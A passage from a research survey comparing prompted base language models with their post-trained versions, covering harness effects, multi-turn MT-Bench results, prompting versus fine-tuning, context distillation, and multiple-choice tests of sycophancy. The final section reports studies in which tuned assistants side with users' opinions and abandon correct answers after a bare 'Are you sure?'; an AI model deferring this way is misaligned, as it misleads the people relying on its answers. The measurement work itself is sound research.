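Even with this help, a base model's score depends on the harness. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in software projects, Qwen3.5-9B-Base fixed 21.9% on a single attempt in the SWE-agent harness and 33.0% in OpenHands. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base did better in SWE-agent, fixing 7.4% there and 4.0% in OpenHands. The 11-point difference for Qwen3.5-9B-Base, with the same weights, is as large as many reported effects of post-training. This is a good reason to treat the paper's comparison with tuned agents, which ran under a different protocol, as descriptive only.

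### A checklist for a fair comparison

| Setting | Hold equal | Vary or report |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Give both models the same plain text, with the same neutral exemplars | Add the chat template for both, and each model's native format. If the base model can't use the template, say so |
| End of the answer | Apply the same stop sequences to both models in plain text | Publish the stop sequences and count blank and run-on answers |
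| Length | Set the same token limit | Count the answers that reach it |
| Sampling | Use the same temperature, top-p and repetition penalty | Repeat the test at a temperature near 0 and at a higher one |
| Attempts | Give both models the same number | Report success on one attempt and on several |
| Long reasoning | Turn it off, or allow both models the same number of tokens | Repeat the test with it on |
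| Reading the answer | Use one extraction rule that works for both models' output | For probabilities, report how much falls on the permitted answers |
| Harness | Give both models the same tools, hints and opening steps | Run both models in each harness and report all four results |

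## Conversations of more than one turn

People often ask an assistant to shorten an answer, correct it or build on it. Prompted base models fall further behind their tuned counterparts in these exchanges than on single questions. Lin and colleagues expected URIAL to handle such conversations because the software can add each finished question and answer to the prompt as another example.

Their evidence is one conversation with the base Llama-2-7B. The user asks for a Bloody Mary recipe, then for ways to make the drink special, thanks the model, and finally asks for a name for it. Every reply fits the request, and the model answers the thanks with a short "You're welcome!" The other three replies all open with "Hello!", including the two that come later in the conversation. One tip is to add hot sauce, which the recipe already contains, and seven of the ten suggested names are "The Bloody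 Mary" or a variation on it. The conversation shows that a base model can stay on topic for four turns, but not how often it does so or whether a tuned model would do better.

### Scores on the follow-up question

MT-Bench's follow-up questions are the same whatever the model answered first. In the nine pairs that Zhao and colleagues compared, the tuned model's lead was usually much larger on the follow-up:

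| Base model | Follow-up, prompted | Follow-up, tuned | Tuned model's lead, follow-up | Tuned model's lead, opening question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3.91 | 5.91 | 2.00 | 1.39 |
| Llama-2-70B | 6.61 | 7.03 | 0.42 | −0.24 |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.65 | 7.42 | 2.77 | 1.45 |
| Llama-3-70B | 5.09 | 8.51 | 3.42 | 1.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.31 | 7.73 | 2.42 | 1.32 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 5.86 | 6.39 | 0.53 | −0.18 |
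| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 5.55 | 7.21 | 1.66 | 1.07 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 7.14 | 8.25 | 1.11 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4 | 5.04 | 9.03 | 3.99 | 1.00 |

Across all nine pairs, the tuned models' average lead over the prompted base models grew from 0.84 points on the opening questions to 2.04 on the follow-ups. Each model continues from its own first answer, so a poor first answer can also make the second one worse. That can't be the whole explanation, because two prompted base models beat their tuned versions on the opening questions and still fell behind on the follow-ups.

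The largest gap probably arose because GPT-4's base model often stopped acting as an assistant after its first answer. Lack of knowledge is an unlikely explanation, since the prompted GPT-4 base model averaged 5.93 on humanities questions over both turns, while Llama-2-7B, a far weaker model, averaged 8.08 with the same kind of prompt.

The exemplars can lower scores on the second turn. As Zhao and colleagues added URIAL's exemplars to the prompt of Mistral-7B v0.2, its scores rose on the opening questions and fell on the follow-ups. The total drop was small, from 5.68 with no prompt to 5.55 with all of URIAL, and Llama-3.1-8B gained slightly, from 5.17 to 5.31. With more SkillMix exemplars, however, follow-up scores kept falling and ended below those of the unprompted models. Each of these exemplars was a single question with a single answer.

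URIAL hurts the tuned Mistral more on the follow-ups than on the opening questions, lowering its follow-up score from 7.18 to 6.48. The raw gap on follow-ups is 1.63 points, and the matched gap is 0.93. Even the matched gap may not come entirely from the weights, because only the base model ran with a repetition penalty. If the penalty covered the earlier conversation, the base model would have had more difficulty reusing its own words when asked to revise an answer.

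### Exemplars that include a follow-up

Zhao and colleagues then wrote two-turn exemplars, with GPT-4o supplying the follow-up questions and answers. They extended URIAL's three exemplars this way, and in other prompts they added three or six two-turn SkillMix exemplars to the original URIAL. Some prompts also had labels such as "Here are 3 multi-turn examples:" to separate the single-turn exemplars from the two-turn ones.

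| Prompt | Mistral v0.2, opening | Mistral v0.2, follow-up | Llama-3.1-8B, opening | Llama-3.1-8B, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 5.68 | 6.25 | 5.17 |
| URIAL | 6.99 | 5.55 | 6.95 | 5.31 |
| URIAL, extended to two turns | 7.18 | 5.68 | 7.31 | 6.44 |
| URIAL and three two-turn exemplars | 7.46 | 5.88 | 7.21 | 6.43 |
| The same with labels | 7.20 | 6.31 | 7.22 | 6.71 |
| URIAL and six two-turn exemplars | 7.18 | 5.89 | 7.14 | 6.26 |
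| The same with labels | 7.24 | 5.78 | 6.89 | 6.33 |
| Tuned model without exemplars | 8.06 | 7.21 | 8.27 | 7.73 |

The best prompt for follow-ups used three two-turn examples and labels. It closed 58% of the gap between the base and tuned versions of Llama, and 46% of the gap for Mistral. Six examples did no better than three.

With that prompt, the base models were no longer especially weak in the second turn. Llama scored 0.51 points lower on follow-ups than on opening questions, and its tuned version scored 0.54 points lower. For Mistral, the drops were 0.89 for the base model and 0.85 for the tuned version. The base models still scored about a point below the tuned models on both turns. These results somewhat overstate the base models' performance, because they come from the best of five prompts, as scored on the same 80 conversations.

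### Why the second turn goes wrong

By the second turn, a URIAL prompt contains three unrelated example questions with answers, the user's first question with its answer, and the user's follow-up. All five questions have the same heading, so the base model may treat the user's first exchange as another unrelated example.

The labels give this explanation some support. With three two-turn exemplars, they raised follow-up scores by 0.43 points for Mistral and 0.28 for Llama. But with six, where confusion should be at least as likely, the scores changed by −0.11 and +0.07. In another experiment, the tuned Mistral received URIAL's questions without their answers, and its score recovered from 4.29 on the opening questions to 6.06 on the follow-ups. Zhao and colleagues credit the recovery to the live exchange, which was by then the only complete one in the prompt. The live conversation evidently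 served as an exemplar, as Lin and colleagues intended, but this also means that the model did not sharply distinguish the conversation from the exemplars.

Alternatively, the model may be copying the format of the exemplars, in which each answer responds to a standalone question. The repeated "Hello!" in the Bloody Mary conversation looks like an example of this. The best test is the extended URIAL prompt, which keeps the same three topics and adds a second turn to each. It raised Llama's follow-up score by 1.13 points but Mistral's by only 0.13, so copying seems to explain much of Llama's difficulty with follow-ups and less of Mistral's.

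Post-training may also teach something that a short prompt does not. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the two base models on SkillMix, whose examples are all single-turn, follow-up scores rose with the number of examples. With the full 4,000, Mistral almost matched its official tuned version. Opening scores, by contrast, had been nearly the same for prompting and fine-tuning with up to 50 examples. The fine-tuned models did better than the unprompted base models, which also had no exemplars in their input to confuse them, so they must have learned something from single questions that carried over to follow-ups.

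Single-turn data doesn't always transfer this well. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-70B separately on about 56,000 Alpaca examples and on 1,000 LIMA examples. The Alpaca version scored 6.64 on MT-Bench's opening questions, level with Meta's tuned model, but only 3.03 on the follow-ups, where Meta's model scored 5.98. The LIMA version fell from 5.85 to 3.50. The base model with URIAL fell from 6.34 to 4.34, so prompting beat both of these fine-tuned versions on the second turn. The Alpaca training cut every example off at 512 tokens, which may have left that model unprepared for long inputs, but the LIMA training allowed 4,096. The two studies also used different base models and training methods, so it is hard to say why only one found good transfer.

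Zhou and colleagues first trained their LIMA model on single-turn examples. It could hold a coherent conversation, but in 6 of 10 test conversations it failed to follow a request within three exchanges. Adding 30 dialogues to the training data raised the share of excellent replies from 45.2% to 76.1%. A few examples in the right format helped in training as well as in a prompt, which suggests that some of what post-training adds here is practice with conversations.

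### Following explicit constraints

A follow-up often sets a condition, such as a word limit, and prompted base models are also weak at meeting conditions in a single request. IFEval tests this with 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check, for instance a length, a keyword or an output format. Huang and colleagues included it in a wider comparison of capabilities. These are the results for Llama-2-13B, with the average of IFEval's four accuracy measures in the last row:

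| Test | Base, no prompt | Base, URIAL | Tuned on LIMA | Tuned on Alpaca | Meta's tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (%) | 36.3 | 30.2 | 22.7 | 22.0 | 21.8 |
| Tool use (out of 100) | not given | 45.5 | 11.8 | 27.9 | 39.8 |
| MT-Bench, opening (1 to 10) | 2.96 | 4.71 | 4.86 | 5.95 | 6.71 |
| MT-Bench, follow-up (1 to 10) | 2.05 | 2.78 | 2.78 | 2.68 | 5.05 |
| IFEval (%) | 30.0 | 25.0 | 25.4 | 35.6 | 44.3 |

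The prompted base model beat Meta's tuned model on factual questions and tool use but did much worse on conversation and constraints. The scoring may partly explain its lead on factual questions, because an answer counted only if it appeared in the first sentence, which penalizes a model that begins with pleasantries.

On IFEval, the base model scored lower with the URIAL prompt than with no prompt. That comparison needs some care because a model can meet certain constraints by accident, as when run-on text exceeds a minimum length. The 19-point gap between the prompted model and Meta's tuned model is more informative. IFEval's lenient measure also accepts an answer that passes once its first or last line is removed, and on that measure the prompted model met all the constraints in 21.4% of prompts and the tuned model in 44.7%. URIAL's greetings therefore can't explain most of the gap. A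 likelier reason is that URIAL's exemplars set no explicit constraints and mostly show the same long, numbered kind of answer.

A model seems to need training on a wide range of constraints to follow them well, and three exemplars cannot provide that range. Fine-tuning on the small LIMA set gave almost the same IFEval score as three exemplars in a prompt, while the much larger Alpaca set added 10 points. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports a similar result for models trained on selected subsets of a dataset. The subsets improved results on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but the full dataset remained better on IFEval.

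### Longer conversations

Recent tests of longer conversations have mostly used tuned models, many of which also get worse in later turns. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), models lost at least 31% of their performance on math problems when the information arrived over several turns instead of all at once. Further training recovered 75% to 100% of the loss.

In *TurnWise*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) built conversations with up to eight user turns in which every question makes sense by itself. They measured how often a judge preferred a model's last answer to GPT-4's answer to the same question asked alone. A version of Olmo 3 7B whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning, mostly on single-turn data, won 23.9% of comparisons when it was also asked the question alone, but 10.0% when the question came at the end of a conversation. The model didn't need the earlier turns to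 answer the question, so their presence must have disrupted its answers. After training on 10,000 more conversations, it won 25.1% with the question alone and 24.1% at the end of a conversation, though its IFEval score fell from 81.3 to 76.7.

Preference training on single questions can similarly make a model worse at follow-up questions. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025), strengthening the effect of preference training on a Qwen2-7B model from 0.5 to 2.0 raised its MT-Bench score on opening questions from 8.14 to 8.51 but lowered its follow-up score from 7.48 to 7.06. *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) reports the same kind of decline in Qwen2.5-7B, using preference data that contained only single-turn dialogues.

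Missing conversation data does not always explain weaker later turns. *Orca 2* (2023) attributes a drop of 1.09 points between turns in its 13-billion-parameter model to this lack of data, but Meta's chat model of the same size dropped by 1.06 in the same table. *MT-Bench-101* (2024) found across 21 models that neither alignment techniques nor chat-specific designs notably improved multi-turn ability. Post-training can also make a later turn worse. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that tuned models abandoned correct answers after a bare objection more often than their base models did.

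The layout of the conversation history also affects a model's answers. *KnowMT-Bench* (2025) gave models the earlier turns either in the usual multi-turn template or joined into one long prompt, and concluded that the template made the models more cautious and wordy. A prompted base model normally gets the whole history as one document, so researchers should run the tuned model with both the template and the single prompt. Graf and colleagues also filled in the earlier assistant turns with answers from a strong model, so that every model continued the same conversation. Doing this for a base model and its tuned counterpart would keep a weak first answer from lowering the score on the second.

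## The same examples used as a prompt and as training data

A prompted base model usually gets a handful of examples, while its tuned counterpart has trained on thousands or even millions. A difference between them can come from the amount of information they received or from the way they received it. Researchers separate these two effects by giving a base model the same examples in a prompt and, in a separate run, as training data.

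### Equal numbers of examples

Zhao and colleagues did this with SkillMix, the set of 4,000 requests and answers they had used for long prompts. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B v0.2 and Llama-3.1-8B on between 3 and 4,000 examples, with five training runs at each dataset size for Mistral and three for Llama. They compared the results with those from their earlier prompts, which could hold up to about 50 examples for Mistral and 250 for Llama.

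On Mistral, prompting and fine-tuning scored almost the same on MT-Bench's opening questions with up to 50 examples. Beyond that, more training examples kept raising the fine-tuned model's score. On Llama, prompting did better with 3 to 30 examples. Fine-tuning needed at least 2,000 examples to match prompting's best score, which was reached with 20 to 30.

For single questions, prompting with a few dozen examples works at least as well as this kind of training on them. When a prompted Mistral does worse than the official tuned version, a model trained on the same few examples does worse by about the same amount, so the prompt itself doesn't cause the gap. However, a prompt can't make use of thousands of examples.

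Prompting may have done better than training on Llama partly because the training was light. Zhao and colleagues used one low learning rate per model, and with three examples the training made only about a dozen small updates to the weights. They also changed the batch size and the number of passes through the data when going from 300 to 1,000 examples. By their listed settings, the run with 1,000 examples made about 120 updates and the run with 300 made about 225, so the curve doesn't isolate the effect of adding examples.

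The quality of the examples mattered for fine-tuning, as it had for prompting. Both models scored clearly lower after training on Evol-Instruct than after training on SkillMix.

Prompting and fine-tuning can change a model's predictions in very different ways even when the resulting scores are similar. The URIAL prompt altered Mistral's predictions mainly at the start of an answer. Fine-tuning on only three examples altered them throughout and by more on average, and fine-tuning on all 4,000 altered them further still. Zhao and colleagues measured this on 25 answers from SkillMix, which the model trained on the full set had already seen, so the last result is weak evidence about new text. The result for three examples is more surprising, because that model scored about the same as a prompted one.

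The two methods can also differ in what a model can do with new facts. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) gave pretrained models controlled sets of information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. With the same data, the prompted models generalized more flexibly overall, though fine-tuned models could sometimes reverse a relation they had learned in one direction if it belonged to a larger structure of knowledge. Adding inferences made with the information in context to the training data improved generalization from fine-tuning.

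Keeping the information equal takes some care. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) gave frontier models 16 example pairs for a task and had them write code to edit a very small model's weights. Their edits matched ordinary fine-tuning on those pairs, but the frontier models had added extra pairs from their own knowledge. When restricted to the original 16, GPT-6 Astra lost about twelve points and Gemini 4 Argon about five. Fine-tuning on both the original and extra pairs performed as well as the unrestricted edits.

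### From a prompt to a training target

Context distillation, which trains a model to behave without a prompt as it did with one, is a different way to move the prompt into the weights. Let *X* be the text that follows the prompt *C*. The training starts from the base model's weights θ and produces new weights φ by minimizing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

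*L*(φ) = Σ *P*(*X* | *C*; θ) log [*P*(*X* | *C*; θ) / *P*(*X*; φ)]

The sum runs over all possible texts *X*. The loss is zero only if the new model without the prompt gives every text the same probability as the old model with it. Splitting the logarithm gives two terms:

*L*(φ) = Σ *P*(*X* | *C*; θ) log *P*(*X* | *C*; θ) − Σ *P*(*X* | *C*; θ) log *P*(*X*; φ)

The first term doesn't depend on φ, so training can change only the second, which is the usual language-modeling loss averaged over text that the prompted model would write. Because the probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, the whole loss splits into a sum of one KL divergence per token. At each position, the new model is trained to match the prompted model's probabilities for every possible next token, which gives it more information than a single correct token would.

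Fine-tuning on the text of the prompt minimizes −log *P*(*C*; φ) instead. This makes the model more likely to write the prompt, but doesn't directly train it on what should follow. Askell and colleagues demonstrated the difference with the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with this list in its prompt predicts 64 next. Models fine-tuned on the list became very confident at counting, but never learned to start at 64, which context distillation would train them to do. Similarly, fine-tuning a model on sample conversations makes it more likely to write similar conversations, while a distilled model should act as if the conversations were in its prompt.

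### The original recipe

The prompt that Askell and colleagues distilled was their set of 14 conversations, in which the assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, followed the same recipe and gave more detail:

1. Put the prompt in front of many passages of text. Half come from the pretraining data. The other half are questions from the website Stack Exchange, each with a top-rated answer labeled as the assistant's.
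2. Run a base model with 52 billion parameters over each passage and store the probabilities of its 50 likeliest tokens at every position.
3. Remove the prompt and train a model to match the stored probabilities on the same passages. A 51st category covers all the remaining tokens.

Bai and colleagues trained on 350 million tokens, less than 0.1% of the 400 billion used in pretraining.

The recipe departs from the formula by taking its passages from existing text instead of the prompted model's own output. For a control, it matters more that the 52-billion-parameter model supplied the targets for models of every size. The smaller models therefore learned from a stronger model as well as from the prompt, so only the largest distilled model is a fair stand-in for its own prompted base model.

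### Helpfulness, honesty and the cost to other abilities

To measure the effect of the prompt, Askell and colleagues wrote about 200 pairs of answers, roughly 50 each for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and a mixed category. A model got a pair right if it favored the better answer. Because the answers varied greatly in length, they mainly scored each answer by log[*P*(*a* | *q*)/*P*(*a*)], which measures how much the question *q* raises the probability of the answer *a*.

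Prompting and distillation both raised the larger models' accuracy, including on harmlessness. The models did best on honesty, which the group found ironic because the same models made things up in conversation. Choosing the more honest of two prepared answers is evidently much easier than giving honest answers.

Distillation also did better on these pairs than fine-tuning on the prompt's text, but most of that advantage disappeared when two short conversations preceded the question. Fine-tuning had apparently taught the model much of the desired behavior, but the model needed a cue that it was in a conversation to produce it. This fits the counting example, where the fine-tuned models could continue a count but didn't start in the middle of one.

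Both methods reduced toxic language by similar amounts in the larger models. However, the prompted and distilled models received a request for a non-toxic completion of a sentence, while the plain base model received only the sentence, so some of the reduction may come from the request. Run-on text also affected the results. When the models went on to write a reply from the user, typically something like "Thanks! This looks great!", average toxicity fell by more than it did with either method, so Askell and colleagues blocked the label that opens the user's turn.

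The prompt did little harm to the large models' other abilities. On two tests of Python programming, it lowered the smaller models' scores but raised those of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. In the prompted version of the task, the assistant also said that it had tested the function and knew it was correct, which may have encouraged better code. On LAMBADA, where a model predicts the last word of a passage, prompting and distillation each slightly lowered performance. Changing the punctuation and spacing of the passages made a much larger difference.

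Contractors also compared the models in conversation about 6,000 times. They preferred the prompted model to its distilled version about 53% of the time, which Askell and colleagues call weak evidence that distillation loses something. Cutting the prompt from 14 conversations to one had a similarly small effect. Contractors preferred the shortened prompt to the full one in 44% of comparisons at 13 billion parameters and 47% at 52 billion.

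Bai and colleagues then started reinforcement learning from distilled models. They describe distillation as "much more like simple prompting" than like the supervised stage in InstructGPT's training.

### The same few examples used three ways

Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, extended the method so that the model can have one input layout when it produces the targets and another when it learns from them. They tested it on a task that turns English questions into database queries, using InCoder, a 6.7-billion-parameter model pretrained on code. The same examples served as a prompt, as the context to distill, or as ordinary training data. The table gives the percentage of correct queries:

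| Use of the examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| In the prompt | 27.7 | 28.2 |
| Distilled into the weights | 22.1 | 27.9 |
| Direct training | 13.4 | 18.9 |

With eight examples, distillation kept almost all of the prompt's benefit, while direct training kept about two-thirds. Distillation had more text to learn from because a model generated extra practice questions and answered them with the examples in its prompt. No person supplied further answers, so the extra text contained only what the model could already produce with the prompt.

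Direct training fell much further behind here than it did for Mistral on MT-Bench. One possible reason is that a database query has to be exactly right, while an MT-Bench answer can earn credit for good presentation, which a model may learn from a few examples with either method.

Distillation doesn't always beat direct training on the same amount of data. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trained a weaker grading model to imitate an expert grader in two ways. In direct training, the model learned from the expert's complete written evaluations. In distillation, it first wrote its own evaluations with the expert's feedback in its prompt, then trained on them without the feedback. Both methods recovered about 80% of the performance gap.

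### A distilled model as a control

A distilled model leaves its whole context window free for the user's conversation. Distillation can also help with format, since many base models can't use a chat template. With the approach of Snell and colleagues, researchers could prompt the base model with the exemplars in plain text, collect its answers, and train it to give the same answers inside the tuned model's template. They could then test both models with the same input.

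The raw gap between the tuned model and the prompted base model then splits into two parts:

raw gap = [*r*(β, chat template, no exemplars) − *r*(φ, chat template, no exemplars)] + [*r*(φ, chat template, no exemplars) − *r*(θ, plain text, *C*)]

The first part is the tuned model's score minus the distilled model's, with both tested in the same format. The second is the change that distillation caused. In the invented test about people who don't exist, the tuned model admitted ignorance on 72% of the questions and the prompted base model on 64%. If the distilled model does so on 60%, the first part is 12 points and the second is −4. A researcher who compared the tuned model only with the distilled model would report a gap of 12 points, a third of which comes from imperfect distillation.

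The drawback is that distillation changes the control's weights. If the distilled model matches the tuned one, pretraining and the prompt were enough to produce the behavior only with some further training. That training may have taught the model to recognize the template's markers or to end its turn. Post-training also teaches these things, so the control can no longer measure how much they contribute.

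Distillation can also improve on the prompt it copies. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, have the model write answers without the prompt, then train it to bring its probabilities at each token closer to those of the prompted model. The older method learns from text that the prompted model wrote, so the student gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes. The new loss also reverses the KL divergence, which pushes the student to concentrate on answers that are likely under the prompt instead of covering all of them. Ye and colleagues distilled a system prompt for medical questions and another for recognizing unsafe statements, with these accuracies (%):

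| Model and task | No prompt | With prompt | Older distillation | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medical | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, safety | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, safety | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

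Both kinds of distilled model beat the prompted model in every row, although the prompted model supplied all the targets. Discussing similar results on math and games, Ye and colleagues point out that the distilled models were trained on problems the original model had not seen. A distilled control can therefore make a prompt look more powerful than it is. These were all tuned models learning a narrow task, so a base model with a general assistant prompt might gain less from distillation.

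Distillation can also affect unrelated abilities. When Ye and colleagues distilled the safety prompt into a small Qwen model, the new method roughly preserved the model's accuracy on medical questions, while the older method left it about 4 points lower than the new one did. Researchers who use a distilled control should also compare it with the prompted base model on other tasks, so that they don't mistake damage from distillation for a benefit of post-training.

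Some studies also distill prompts into models that are already partly tuned. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, used this method as a baseline for Llama-2. On one set of harmful requests, it lowered an automatic harm score from 6.28 to 3.58 for the 7B model and from 6.05 to 0.04 for the 13B model. Both models had already been trained on the Alpaca instruction data, so these reductions can't show how a prompt would affect the base models.

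Other methods leave the original weights unchanged. For example, *Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs* (2025) trains only one new token, which is meant to have the same effect as a long system prompt. Used as a control, this token would leave almost all of the base model's context free, but researchers couldn't read it as they can a prompt to check what it contains.

*RoDeL* (Yan, Mao et al., 2026) uses context distillation to store documents in a model so that it can answer questions about them later. The base model is frozen, and training changes only two adapters, which are small, removable sets of added weights. One adapter is for the student and the other is for the teacher, which has the document in its context. Training the teacher improves the answers, but a control would have to leave it untrained, because the teacher's targets are supposed to show what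 the original base model does with the prompt.

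## Multiple-choice tests of opinion and deference to the user

Tuned assistants often agree with a user who is wrong, a tendency called sycophancy. Researchers disagree about whether assistants acquire it in post-training or inherit it from the base model, and much of the evidence on both sides comes from multiple-choice tests.

### Reading the answer from one token

In such a test, the user states an opinion and asks a question with lettered options. The prompt ends where the letter belongs. Software then reads the model's probability for each letter and rescales these probabilities to add up to 1, as Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart did with decisions in games. With two options, the rescaled probability of the option the user favors is the model's rate of agreement on that question.

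Multiple-choice tests suit base models because the models don't have to write text that could be affected by a stopping rule, sampling setting or grader. The models can also take the tests without exemplars, since the prompt shows that a letter comes next.

A model may prefer one letter whatever the question, so researchers need to vary which option gets which letter. Yao and colleagues checked whether each model would write its most probable letter by letting it continue from the same position. The models almost always did, although the base Mistral model wrote no letter on up to a tenth of the prompts.

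### Model-written evaluations and a failed replication

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) used language models to write large sets of test questions. In the sets on sycophancy, a user gives a short biography that reveals their view on politics, philosophy or natural language processing research, then asks a question with two possible answers. A model that ignored the biography would side with the user about half the time. The prompt labels the speakers "Human" and "Assistant" and begins the answer with words such as "I believe the best answer is". This is about the least text needed to set up a base model as an assistant.

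According to later accounts, larger models agreed with the user more, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made little difference, so the largest pretrained models already agreed strongly. Perez and colleagues did not find this surprising, because people in online discussions often talk to others who share their views.

The blogger nostalgebraist found it very surprising that a base model would agree with the user almost every time. A base model should agree about as often as the assistant described in the prompt would, and nothing in the prompt suggests that the assistant is almost certain to agree. In 2023 nostalgebraist ran the questions about language-processing research on OpenAI's base models. The model davinci sided with the user 53.7% of the time and davinci-002 53.5%, both barely above chance. Of OpenAI's tuned models, only the later ones clearly agreed with users.

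Several people then looked for a difference in method that could explain the conflict. Nostalgebraist had averaged the probability of the agreeing answer, while Perez and colleagues had counted the questions on which that answer was the more likely one. These statistics can differ greatly, since a model that gives the agreeing answer a probability of 55% on every question scores 55% by the average and 100% by the count. But when nostalgebraist computed the count, the results were very similar to the averages.

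The first runs had also left out the words "I believe the best answer is". Adding them moved davinci to 56.7% and davinci-002 to 52.6%, so the missing words weren't the explanation either. Some readers suspected that the model with no RLHF was not a base model, because Anthropic had sometimes used context distillation to train an assistant prompt into a model before RLHF. Perez replied that the study had not used context distillation. The remaining possible explanation is that the two companies' models differ in other ways, such as their training data, which outsiders can't compare.

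Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, repeated the opinion test on three recent open models. They had GPT-4o-mini judge which side each written response took and dropped responses with no clear stance. They also ran a test of rebuttals, in which a user disputes a correct answer to a math or medical question:

| Model | Sides with user, base | Sides with user, released | Gives up correct answer, base | Gives up correct answer, released |
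|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 71.4% | 91.7% | 65.9% | 42.6% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 71.6% | 93.5% | 78.4% | 67.9% |
| Tülu-3-8B | 72.1% | 93.5% | 59.0% | 45.7% |

On opinion questions, the base models' scores already exceeded 50% by about half as much as the released models' scores did. This result falls between the two earlier ones, but the scoring differs from both. Recent base models may also have learned some agreeableness from chatbot text in their pretraining data. The base models gave in to rebuttals more often than the released models did.

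### Gap, push and flip

Yao and colleagues argue that studies disagree partly because a change of answer depends both on how strongly the user's claim influences the model and on how firmly the model held its original answer. They measured these separately in 13 checkpoints, or saved versions, of 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. The checkpoints form five lineages, each running from a base model to a released assistant. Two of the lineages share the Llama-3.1 base.

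The questions came from four datasets with right and wrong answers. Each model answered every question once without a suggestion and then 80 more times with one added sentence, such as "I think the answer is B." The sentence named either the correct option or one fixed wrong option. The main analysis used questions that the model got right without a suggestion, paired with suggestions that named the wrong option.

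Let *â* be the model's own answer and *x* the option that the suggestion *s* names. *P*₀ gives the letter probabilities without a suggestion, and *P*ₛ gives them with it. The gap is the lead of the model's answer over the named option, in log-odds:

gap₀ = log *P*₀(*â*) − log *P*₀(*x*)

gapₛ = log *P*ₛ(*â*) − log *P*ₛ(*x*)

The push is the part of that lead that the suggestion takes away:

push = gap₀ − gapₛ

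A flip occurs when *x* becomes the model's top answer. This requires a push at least as large as gap₀.

Suppose that C is correct and the user suggests B. Without the suggestion, a base model gives C 60% and B 20%. With it, the model gives C 30% and B 60%, so its answer flips. The log odds of C over B fall from 1.10 (log 3) to −0.69 (log 0.5), a shift of 1.79. The tuned model starts with 96% on C and 1% on B, so its log odds are 4.56. The same shift lowers them to 2.77, which leaves C 16 times as likely as B, and the answer stays the same. The suggestion divided the odds of C over B by six in both models, but a flip rate would show an effect only in the base model.

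Yao and colleagues found a similar pattern. Post-training multiplied the lead of a model's answer over the runner-up by a factor of about 2 to 20, while accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU changed by no more than 3 points. Within each model, the push from a suggestion differed by at most a factor of two or three between answers with small and large leads, so the lead mostly determined whether the answer flipped. The tuned models flipped less often than their base models on these single questions, even though the suggestions pushed them at least as much.

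The same larger leads also make a tuned model less likely to give up a wrong answer when the user suggests the right one, so a low flip rate is weak evidence of good judgment. To compare two models fairly, Yao and colleagues sorted each model's questions into five groups by gap₀ and compared the models where their gaps were similar.

### Ten comparisons between suggestions

They also varied who made the claim and how forcefully. The speaker could be the user, a professor, a stranger, or a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". The claim could be tentative, plain or insistent. One control sentence only mentioned an option: "One of the listed options is B."

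Yao and colleagues compared the average push of the sentences in ten pairs to see whether base models already rank these suggestions as tuned models do. In 196 of 200 cases (ten pairs across five lineages and four datasets), the same sentence had the stronger push in both the base model and the released model. The order never changed in seven of the ten pairs.

The 200 cases are not independent, because the pairs share sentences and two lineages share a base model. Most of the pairs are also not about credibility. Three compare a real claim with a mention of an option, and several compare stronger with weaker wording. Only one compares a professor with the unreliable stranger. In two others, the insisting user ranks above the professor, which is hard to reconcile with weighing sources by expertise.

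Mentioning an option without making any claim about it had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement. In the base models, the unreliable stranger had about the same effect as a mention, while the professor and the user added roughly one unit of log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 2.7. Only the post-trained models discounted the unreliable stranger, and only slightly. Post-training also raised the additional effect of the professor and the user to between two and four units in OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but left it roughly unchanged in the Llama-3.1 models.

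The base models responded to the stated opinion itself, not only to the mention of an answer letter, and post-training mostly widened the gaps in a ranking they already had. Yao and colleagues tested every model in both plain text and the chat template, and the result did not depend on the format, so a difference in format is an unlikely explanation.

### Objections after the answer

In a separate test, the model answered first and the user then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," without giving a reason or naming an alternative. The base models of Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral mostly kept their correct answers on MMLU, giving up at most 20% at almost every level of firmness and close to none of the firmest fifth. The released models gave up more than half of their loosely held answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest ones.

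The effect of post-training varied by stage. In the Tülu-3 lineage, the model deferred to the user most after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training reduced this deference. In the OLMo-2 lineage, the rate of deference rose at each stage.

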